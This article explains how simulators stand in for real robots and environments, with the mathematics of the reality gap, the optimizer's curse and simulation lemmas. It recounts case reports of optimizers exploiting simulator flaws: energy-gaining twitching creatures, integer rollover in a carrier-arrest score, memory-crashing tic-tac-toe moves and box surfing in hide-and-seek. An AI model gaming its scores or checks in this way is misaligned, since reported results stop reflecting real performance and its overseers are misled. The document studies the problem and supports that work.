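# Simulators as substitute test environments and agents that exploit their flaws

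## What a simulator stands in for

A simulator is a program that computes what happens next after an agent acts. Engineers use one in place of a real robot, vehicle or other system to train or test a learning agent. Some simulators are written by hand, usually from the laws of mechanics. Others, called learned simulators or world models, are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. All of them only approximate the real environment, so training an agent to score highly in a simulator sometimes produces behaviour whose high score depends on something true in the simulator but false in the real environment. This behaviour is called simulator exploitation.

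### Reasons for simulating

The most obvious reason to use a simulator instead of a real robot is to save time. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites a 1994 experiment in which Floreano and Mondada evolved controllers for collision-free navigation on a real Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. In each generation, an evolutionary algorithm tests a population of controllers and breeds new ones from those that scored better. Each generation took 39 minutes, so the hundred generations took 65 hours.

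Jakobi evolved a harder behaviour in simulation. The robot had to drive up a T-shaped maze, remember which side a light had shone from, and turn that way at the junction. This took around 1,000 generations, each with 300 evaluations of ten 15-second trials. A real robot would have needed 45 million seconds, or over 17 months of continuous running. A workstation simulated the trials in about four hours, roughly 3,000 times faster. Because this task differs from the earlier one, comparing their figures does not give the speed-up for any single behaviour, but few laboratories would have tried the maze task on hardware at all.

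Physical robots also need a person or machine to reset them before every trial and record how they did. Their batteries run down, and untrained controllers break them by moving them randomly. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) adds that collecting real data can be hazardous as well as expensive. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator can repeat an experiment exactly, which a physical robot never quite does.

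Graphics processors have since made simulated experience much faster to generate. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for humanoid robots in that time on one consumer graphics card by running thousands of simulated robots at once. They wanted the speed because engineers usually train a policy, put it on the robot, discover something the simulator left out, correct the simulator and train again from the start, and they may repeat this many times.

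### States, actions and scores

The state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, speeds and the position of a cup on the table. An action is the command the agent issues at one moment. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. The reward is a number that scores each moment, for instance by how closely a walking robot matches the speed an operator requested. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes, and the return is the total reward it collects in one episode. In the evolutionary robotics literature, a policy is usually called a "controller" and the return is called "fitness".

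In notation, let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, $o_t$ what the agent's sensors report of it, and $a_t$ the action. The policy $\pi$ and the dynamics $P$ then take turns:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", since both rules may involve chance. For the same reason one episode says little, and researchers compare policies by their expected return over an episode of $T$ steps,

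$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward. (Many papers also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that late rewards count for less.) A simulator has its own dynamics $P_{\text{sim}}$, which differ from the real $P_{\text{real}}$, and so every policy has two expected returns, $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$. The optimizer, meaning the procedure that searches for good policies, raises the first. The engineer wants the second.

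### Two jobs for one program

A simulator can provide both the experience a policy learns from and the score people use to judge that policy. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the documentation of a widely used physics engine, describes both uses: assessing control strategies before anyone runs them on a physical system, and designing those strategies by numerical optimization with the simulator in the inner loop. According to the chapter, no simulation is ever fast enough for the second use, because any gain in speed allows a larger search. The two uses are hard to separate in an evolutionary algorithm like Jakobi's, which learns only from the score.

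Developers also use simulators solely for scoring. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind compared versions of a robot-control model in MuJoCo to reduce the number of slow trials on real robots. The time saved can be small compared with Jakobi's. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) reports 128 evaluation episodes an hour in simulation and 40 on the physical robot. But a thorough test needs many episodes. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists conditions that vary in ordinary use, including camera angle, the wording of the instruction, objects' starting positions and table height. The number of combinations grows quickly. The paper adds that people who score real trials by hand introduce biases.

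Researchers often use the same simulator for both training and testing. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a policy to walk a humanoid over rough ground in 0.77 minutes on four data-centre processors. They generated experience in a version of MuJoCo, used it to train a learned simulator in which the policy could practise even faster, and then scored the policy in MuJoCo again. The policies have not yet run on a real robot. *RoboLab* (2026) argues that the common practice of training and testing in the same simulated environment encourages policies to overfit to the simulator's quirks. Its benchmark takes policies trained on real-world data and uses simulation only to test them.

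### How a physics engine moves time forward

Most of the quirks come from the way a physics engine computes motion. The engine cannot compute motion continuously, so it advances in time steps of length $h$, often around a thousandth of a second. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) divides each step into collision detection, contact resolution and time integration.

Time integration is the easiest to see. The engine adds up the forces, divides by mass to get an acceleration $a_t$, and updates velocity $v$ and position $q$:

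$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}.$$

This scheme, semi-implicit Euler, treats the acceleration as constant throughout each step. If the acceleration changes during the step, the result is slightly wrong, and the errors can add energy that no force supplied. The MuJoCo documentation warns that this can happen with fast-spinning, lopsided bodies under some integration schemes.

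The engine detects collisions by computing the signed distance $\phi$ between two shapes, which is positive when they are apart and negative when they overlap. It checks this distance only at each time step. An object moving at 10 metres a second travels about 17 cm in a step of one sixtieth of a second, so it can pass through a 5 cm wall without overlapping it at any moment the engine checks. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, the guide to another engine, calls this tunneling and lists it among the usual results of too large a step.

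Once the engine has found an overlap it has to push the bodies apart. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, give the simplest rule, a spring that acts only during overlap:

$$f = k \cdot \max(0, -\phi),$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the contact. Suppose a 1 kg block reaches the floor at 1 metre a second, with $k$ at 100,000 newtons per metre, a step of a hundredth of a second, and gravity left out. At the moment of touching there is no overlap and so no force, and the block moves 1 cm into the floor. The engine now finds 1 cm of overlap and computes a force of 1,000 newtons, which acts for the whole of the next step and adds 10 metres a second upwards. The block leaves the floor at 9 metres a second with 81 times the energy it arrived with. With a step ten times shorter, the force builds up and fades over about ten steps, and the block leaves at very nearly the speed at which it came.

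Modern engines are designed to avoid anything so crude. DART applies impulses (sudden changes of velocity) to stop bodies from entering each other, and MuJoCo computes all the contact forces at once by solving an optimization problem. These methods have their own side effects. Kurtz and Castro describe a "gliding" error in a popular family of them, in which a sliding object hovers above the surface at a height that grows with its speed. In MuJoCo's version, the error does not vanish as the time step shrinks.

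Simulators also simplify geometry. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the shape that tightly stretched wrapping would take around it. A mug that looks hollow on screen therefore collides as if it were solid, unless the user has first split it into convex pieces. By default, the engine also skips collision checks between two parts that share a joint, so a shin can pass into the thigh if no joint limit stops it.

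Designers mostly know about these errors and accept them. Kurtz and Castro trace the fixed-step approach to computer graphics and games, which favour speed over accuracy. Simulation tools for aircraft and cars adjust the step to keep the estimated error within a bound, but they have been too slow for robot learning. The errors are not always small. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), which compares the main methods, found that some common approximations "can severely widen the reality gap".

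### Kinds of mismatch

The reality gap is the mismatch between a simulator and the environment it stands in for. Contact is one source of it, and Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue many more.

Some simulator flaws are errors in the dynamics. A real robot's battery loses voltage as it drains or comes under sudden load, which reduces the motors' torque. Few simulators model the battery, so the simulated robot can accelerate as hard at the end of a run as at the beginning.

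Observations and actuation (the path from command to movement) also differ between simulation and reality. A real depth camera tends to lose data along the edges of objects, while many simulated ones add the same Gaussian noise everywhere. A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded torque at once, but a real one lags, and its firmware may filter the command in ways the manufacturer does not disclose.

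The reward or the test of success can also differ between simulation and the real world. A simulator can track exactly which parts have collided, and a reward can use that information. The real robot may have no sensor that detects these collisions, so researchers have to measure success another way in real trials.

The last kind concerns coverage. The simulator may be right about every situation it includes but leave out situations that the robot will meet. Training on real hardware does not prevent this. Jakobi describes controllers that researchers at Sussex evolved on a real camera-guided robot to approach a white triangle and not a white square. They were about 80% reliable under suitable lighting but failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day. A simulator can also include too much, for example by starting an episode with an object at an exact position and speed that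 nobody could arrange in a real room.

Agents without bodies have these problems too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, classify the problems of language-model agents in much the same way. When an agent trains with software tools that always respond and then encounters one that times out, they class this as a mismatch in dynamics.

### The gap and the loss

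The reality gap belongs to the simulator. Transfer loss belongs to a particular policy in that simulator, and is the drop in its score when it moves to the real environment:

$$L(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi).$$

Aljalbout and colleagues draw the same distinction, though they call the second quantity the performance gap and take its absolute value. Liu and colleagues keep the sign, which is more useful here because exploitation makes the simulated score too high. A small loss doesn't prove quality, because a robot that falls over immediately in both settings also has almost no loss.

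The two quantities can come apart in either direction. Jakobi's maze simulator was about 300 lines of code and did not contain a junction, yet the controller evolved in it succeeded in all sixty real trials. The opposite case is easier to miss. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics part of the reality gap as an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\text{real}}\left[D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right],$$

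where $D$ measures how far the two predictions differ. The average runs over states and actions that occur in the real environment. A block 1 cm deep in a rigid floor is not among them, so whatever the simulator does with such a block adds nothing to the measured gap. A simulator could do very well on this measure and still contain a state from which blocks shoot upwards at nine times their arrival speed.

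The flaw is harmless for a policy that never visits that state. But an optimizer tries many policies and keeps those with the highest $J_{\text{sim}}$, and if the reward is for height, a policy that drives blocks into the floor will score very well. So when an optimizer has selected a policy for its high score in a simulator, that score may come from exploiting a flaw.

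## Why an optimizer finds flaws that testing misses

An optimizer can select a policy with an inflated simulated score in two ways. It may have compared so many policies that the winner scored highest mostly by luck, or it may have adjusted a policy step by step until the policy spent its time in situations the simulator gets wrong. Neither requires a deliberate search for flaws. New test runs in the same simulator reveal a lucky score, but not one inflated by the simulator's errors.

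### Selection among noisy scores

Suppose every policy an optimizer tries has a true value of 0, and each simulated score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one score is right on average, but the highest of several is too high on average. The best score averages about 1.5 among ten candidates, 3.2 among a thousand and 4.9 among a million, although the winning policy's true value is still 0. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values for small numbers of candidates and a good approximation for large ones. The average grows slowly, since it can never exceed $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for $n$ candidates.

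Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They show that the chosen option will disappoint on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

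$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the second because no estimate is higher than that of $i^*$. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and $i'$ does not depend on them. The disappointment on the left therefore averages zero or more.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. With three such options, it is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1 instead, it falls to 0.54, because the best option is more often chosen for its true value. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 for this second case. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the mistake to an error in their simulation model.

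Disappointment also shrinks when the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time, and the winner's estimate is right on average. Policies tested in the same simulator share many errors, so testing a million similar policies inflates the best score less than it would if their errors were independent.

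### Simulation optimization bias and the optimality gap

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this reasoning to robots. Engineers rarely know a robot's exact masses, friction and delays, so they can draw these parameters at random and train on several versions of the simulator. Let $\xi$ be one such draw and $J(\pi, \xi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator it produces. The engineer would like a high average over all possible draws, $J(\pi)$, but the optimizer can only raise the average over the $n$ draws it has, $\hat J_n(\pi)$:

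$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big], \qquad \hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\xi_i).$$

The simulation optimization bias is the expected amount by which the best score on $n$ draws exceeds the best score achievable on average over all of them:

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_{\pi} J(\pi).$$

Jensen's inequality shows that $b_n$ is never negative. For a convex function, the inequality states that the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average, and taking a maximum is a convex operation. The argument is also easy to follow directly. On any set of draws, the best score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy $\pi$, so

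$$\max_{\pi'} \hat J_n(\pi') \ge \hat J_n(\pi).$$

Averaging both sides over the draws turns the right-hand side into $J(\pi)$. The resulting inequality holds for every $\pi$, including the policy with the highest $J$, so $b_n \ge 0$. The bias is zero only if a single policy is best, or tied for best, on practically every set of draws.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person can adjust the spring but does not know which planet it is, and the aim is to fly as low as possible. If the optimizer has only one draw, it can choose a setting that keeps the catapult from firing on that planet, so the simulated height is zero. No single setting does this on both planets, so the best achievable average height is above zero, and the simulated result is too good whichever planet is drawn. With thirty draws, the bias was still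 about 0.9 metres.

More draws reduce the bias on average. Leaving out each of $n+1$ draws in turn gives $n+1$ smaller sets, and a policy's average score over all the draws equals the mean of its averages over these sets. A single policy can't score higher on this measure than policies chosen separately for each set. The expected best score therefore falls or stays the same with each extra draw.

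A related quantity, the optimality gap, measures how much worse a policy is than the best one available:

$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi).$$

The bias concerns the score, while the gap concerns the policy. In the example where every policy is worth 0, the winner among a million has a gap of 0, although its score is 4.9 too high. Both quantities matter to an engineer who wants to know how far the winning policy $\pi_n$ will drop when it meets new draws. Adding and subtracting $\max_\pi J(\pi)$ gives the answer:

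$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(\pi_n) - J(\pi_n)\big] = b_n + \mathbb{E}\big[G(\pi_n)\big].$$

This sum corresponds to the disappointment in Smith and Winkler's analysis. Nobody can compute either term exactly, because both involve infinitely many draws. Muratore and colleagues estimate the gap by training rival policies on new draws and comparing them with the candidate on those same draws. They keep training until the estimate is small enough.

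### Movement toward the flaw

So far the errors have been like random noise added to the scores of a list of candidates. But an optimizer also changes its policy in response to the scores, and the policy determines which states the agent visits. If the simulator has an error in some rarely visited state, and the error raises the score, training will move the policy toward that state.

Suppose that one random episode in a million reaches a flaw. A designer who runs 1,000 random tests has a chance of meeting it of

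$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

A flaw that appears once in a million episodes would appear about 100 times in a training run of 100 million, even if the policy never learned anything. Jakobi's maze experiment in the 1990s already used three million simulated trials, enough for such a flaw to appear about three times.

But the policy learns, so 100 is an underestimate. When an episode earns an unusually high return, a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions in it more likely, and an evolutionary algorithm produces more controllers like the one that earned it. If each update doubled the chance of reaching the flaw, twenty updates would raise it from one in a million to near certainty. The designer's tests have no such feedback, so the thousandth is no more likely to find the flaw than the first.

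*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much feedback can speed up a search for failures of trained agents. The same arithmetic applies to rare simulator flaws. A tester who samples at random needs at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes to be confident that an agent fails less than once in $1/\epsilon$ episodes. One of the agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. When it started from random poses, finding one fall took a median of 110,000 episodes.

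They then trained a neural network to predict which starting poses lead to falls, using records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. By sampling many poses and trying the one the network rated most dangerous, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the same method reduced the median from 1,000 episodes to 5. The method worked because the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent were related to those of the final one. Similarly, an optimizer needs some earlier success near the flaw to build on.

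### Accuracy everywhere and accuracy where the policy goes

A sufficiently accurate simulator would rule out serious exploitation. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) worked out how accurate it has to be. They studied agents that build a model of an unknown environment as they explore it, and needed to know when the model was good enough to plan with. They call a model an $\alpha$-approximation if, for every state and action, every expected reward and transition probability is within $\alpha$ of its true value.

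Their simulation lemma, in the version where later rewards count for less, states that if $\alpha$ is small enough then

$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Because the lemma covers every policy, it also covers the one the optimizer picks. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in the simulator and $\pi^*$ the best in reality. Then

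$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \ge J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

However hard the optimizer searches, it can lose at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best real policy.

The requirement on $\alpha$ is extremely strict. For $N$ states, $T$ steps and a maximum return of $G_{\max}$, Kearns and Singh need $\alpha$ to be on the order of $(\varepsilon / (N T G_{\max}))^2$. With 1,000 states, 100 steps, a maximum return of 100 and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is $10^{-14}$, up to a constant factor. A robot has infinitely many states, so this version does not apply to it directly.

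Later versions don't depend on the number of states but still use the largest error anywhere in the simulator. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound that grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps, and the bound multiplies the one-step error by a factor on the order of 10,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the tightest possible version, including the constants. A better bound for a simulator that is badly wrong in a few places therefore has to use more information than the size of the largest error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from the way people train simulators.

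For a single policy, there is an exact formula in place of a worst-case bound. Jamieson gives it in matrix form in course slides at the University of Washington. If the simulator has the right rewards and starting states but the wrong dynamics, the transfer loss is

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\text{sim}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \delta_\pi(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

$$\delta_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_{\text{real}}^{\pi}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_{\text{real}}^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

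Here $V_{\text{real}}^{\pi}(s')$ is the return the policy would go on to collect in reality from state $s'$, so $\delta_\pi$ measures how much better off the agent is after one simulated step than after the corresponding real one. For example, a simulated walking robot's shin might pass through its thigh during a stride. In the next simulated state the leg is swinging forward, while on the real robot the two parts would have jammed, so $\delta_\pi$ is positive at that step.

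The expectation in the formula is taken over the states the policy visits in the simulator, and the usual measure of the reality gap can leave out those states. Since $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + L(\pi)$, an optimizer can raise the simulated return by increasing either the real return or the loss, and the simulated score alone is not enough to tell which it did.

The sign of $\delta_\pi$ also matters. A simulator's errors might favour the agent in half of all states and hurt it in the other half, so that they cancel out for a random policy. Training moves the policy towards the states where the errors favour the agent, so they no longer cancel out.

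Learned simulators show this clearly, because they are reliable only near their training data. A second version of the simulation lemma in the survey adds a term for how far a policy departs from the one that collected the data, and optimization usually increases that distance. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested simulators of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, trained on 10,000 recorded rows in which the robot never fell. The simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately. Walking policies trained inside the simulators fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a reference policy.

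A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that almost every simulator ranks some policies in the wrong order. The paper calls a simulator exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that contain at least one policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. For such a set, a simulator is exploitable unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the simulator as in reality, or all do equally well in at least one of the two.

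The proof looks at small changes to a policy. If a change raises the simulated return and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it form a misranked pair, and a training step that makes this change worsens real performance. If no such change exists, the slopes of the two returns must point in the same direction everywhere, so both returns rank the policies identically. But the theorem puts no minimum on the size of the reversal, and both policies in the pair may be so poor that no optimizer would keep either. The paper therefore also derives a horizon short enough to exclude reversals above a chosen size.

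### Comparison with overfitting

A machine learning model overfits when it does well on its training data by fitting accidents in that data. The simulation optimization bias is the same kind of error. The optimizer fits accidents in the draws it trained on, so its score on those draws is too high. Training on more draws reduces the bias, and testing on fresh draws reveals it. If an engineer reruns the winner among the million worthless policies with new random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulator's random choices), its score will average 0.

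Exploiting a simulator flaw differs from overfitting when every run shares the flaw. In ordinary machine learning, a held-out test set works because it comes from the same source as the cases the model will handle in use. Fresh simulated episodes come from the same program as the training episodes, so a policy that gains energy from a contact error will gain it again under every seed. More training data usually reduces overfitting, but here it can make the problem worse, since more episodes from the same program give the optimizer more chances to find the flaw.

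The score of the winning policy $\pi_n$ can be too high for both reasons at once:

$$\hat J_n(\pi_n) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_n) = \underbrace{\hat J_n(\pi_n) - J(\pi_n)}_{\text{luck in the draws}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_n) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_n)}_{\text{error shared across draws}}.$$

The simulation optimization bias and the optimality gap measure only the effect of luck in which simulator versions are drawn. Suppose an honest policy earns 10 in every version of the simulator and on the real robot, while an exploiting policy earns 50 in every version and nothing on the real robot. The best score on any set of draws is 50, and so is the best average over all draws, so the bias is 0. The exploiting policy's optimality gap is also 0, even though its transfer loss is 50.

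If the exploit works in only one version out of twenty and earns nothing in the others, its average over all versions drops to 2.5, and the honest policy is best with 10. An optimizer that trains on a single draw will still choose the exploit whenever it draws the flawed version. The optimizer's expected best score is $0.05 \times 50 + 0.95 \times 10 = 12$, so the bias is 2. Here the bias does reflect the exploit, and fresh draws will usually expose it.

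Muratore and colleagues introduce the bias to describe what happens when an optimizer exploits a simulator's modelling errors. Their formula captures those errors only to the extent that they vary between simulated versions. They acknowledge that this assumes the range of simulated versions covers the real system, which they write "can not be guaranteed". For example, randomizing a mug's mass and friction doesn't correct a physics engine that treats every mug as solid. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues point out more generally that a simulator remains an approximation even when engineers have measured all of its parameters very accurately.

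The remedy Smith and Winkler propose for the optimizer's curse has the same limitation. They recommend treating each estimate sceptically and mixing it with a prior estimate, meaning what one would have expected before the analysis. If true values vary around 0 with variance $\tau^2$ and the estimates have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,\tilde v_i.$$

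When all the policies are worth 0, $\tau^2$ is 0 and the adjustment correctly shrinks the winner's 4.9 to 0. But if an engineer averages an exploiting policy's score over 10,000 episodes, $\sigma^2$ will be close to 0, and the adjustment will leave the inflated score almost unchanged. To correct the score, the engineer would have to include in the calculation the possibility of a shared flaw, and repeated runs of one simulator provide no estimate of its size.

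### When an optimizer misses the flaw

An optimizer often fails to find a flaw, sometimes because it doesn't search enough. Choosing the best of ten candidates inflates the score much less than choosing the best of a million. Many algorithms also improve a policy in small steps and stop at the first local optimum they reach, even if an exploit elsewhere would score higher. Stopping training early limits exploitation too. For the same reasons, a weak search can miss behaviour that would work well in reality.

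Some flaws are also very hard to reach. Suppose an exploit requires twenty correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A random policy gets all twenty right about once in $4^{20}$ episodes, or roughly a trillion, so a run of 100 million episodes has about a 0.01% chance of including the exploit. But if each correct choice earns a small reward, the optimizer can learn the choices one at a time, at an average of four guesses each, or about eighty in total. A flaw's rarity under random behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is, and it matters more whether scores rise along the way to it.

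Finally, an optimizer will exploit a flaw only if doing so raises its reward. If a simulator makes carpet far too slippery, a walking robot will fall there and score badly, so training will teach it to avoid even carpets it could cross in reality. This makes the robot less useful, but it doesn't inflate its simulated score.

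## Case reports of exploited physics and game engines

Researchers have published many accounts of optimizers that raised their scores by exploiting flaws in hand-written simulators. Two collections contain most of the best-known ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers stories about evolutionary algorithms from the people who ran them, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for machine learning more broadly. How each exploit worked depended on which part of the simulator was wrong.

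### Numerical integration

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved both the bodies and the small neural networks of virtual creatures. The bodies were made of connected blocks, and the networks set the torque at each joint. When Sims selected for fast swimming, some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first computed motion with a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement but could build up errors when parts moved fast.

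The simplest Euler method moves each part using its old velocity, whereas the semi-implicit version described earlier uses the new one. Take a small part swinging on a springy joint, with displacement $x$, velocity $v$ and a constant $\omega$ that sets how fast it swings. One time step gives

$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+h} = v_t - h\,\omega^2 x_t.$$

The part's energy is proportional to $E = v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$, which in reality stays constant if nothing drives or slows the part. Substituting the two updates into $E$ gives

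$$E_{t+h} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_t,$$

so every step adds energy. With a step of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% more energy each second. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about fifty-fold each second. The creatures' joints were more complicated than this, but the example shows how an error too small to notice in a slow stroke could power a fast twitch. The twitching part pushed against the water, and the water's resistance drove the creature forward.

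Sims later used a method that estimates its own error at each step and shortens the step when the error is too large.

### Collision handling

Selecting for jumping exposed another bug in the same simulator. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a particular way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air.

Cheney's team, which built on Sims's work, evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used smaller time steps for robots with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable, and larger steps for robots with few. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so they were simulated in large steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, and when the engine detected the collision, it pushed them out with an upward force. The robots gained energy from this correction, like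 the block in the earlier example, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

This case is unusual because the robot's design determined how accurately the engine simulated it. If the team had checked the simulator only on large robots, they would have seen small time steps and little sinking into the ground. They fixed the problem by increasing the damping of ground contact, setting a minimum robot size and changing how the time step was calculated.

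Agents also exploit bugs in commercial game engines. In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players train robots that evolve during play, and they can build walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

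### Arithmetic and memory limits

In 1997, Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane's hook catches the cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums to slow the plane smoothly. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Since the evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bugs, Feldt suspected the simulator.

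The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. If the software braked hard enough, the force the simulator calculated as the hook caught the cable could become too large for the computer to store and roll over to zero. A counter that holds numbers up to 65,535 does the same when it reaches 65,536. The simulator then recorded no stress at all, although the same settings on a real carrier would have produced an enormous force. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. Standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity and it is integers that usually roll over, so the exact calculation that failed is unclear.)

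This exploit probably appeared early because a controller only had to apply a lot of pressure to trigger it. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find software bugs, and this work helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

A memory limit caused a different failure in the same year, when a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, encoded moves in a way that let it choose squares extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the match. Networks that opened with such a move often won, so evolution favoured them.

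### A missing physical law

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow ball of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. An evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements with the lowest energy under that model and put all the atoms at the same point.

Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances. A model that omits this repulsion can rate a pile of overlapping atoms far above any real molecule. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model lowers the energy by one unit for every pair of atoms within bonding distance. Each of the 60 atoms in a buckyball has three neighbours, which makes 90 pairs. Sixty atoms at one point make $60 \times 59 / 2 = 1{,}770$ pairs, so the pile scores almost twenty times better. A researcher who tested this model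 only on realistic molecules would never see the problem, because the atoms in those molecules do not overlap.

The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from sharing a point. The algorithm then found low energies that violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

The energy model here had no time steps or collisions, and it served as both the simulator and the score. Lehman and colleagues therefore group the case with badly chosen scores rather than simulator bugs, alongside a geological example from Marc Schoenauer. He used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Its layouts, which were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, did very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert rejected them, saying that no one with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

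### Actuation and contact in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used reinforcement learning to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Seekers earned a reward when they could see a hider, and hiders earned one when all of them were out of sight. The arena had walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could grab and move the boxes and ramps, or lock them so that the other team could not move them. Agents received no direct reward for using these objects.

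After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building. The OpenAI researchers thought this would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

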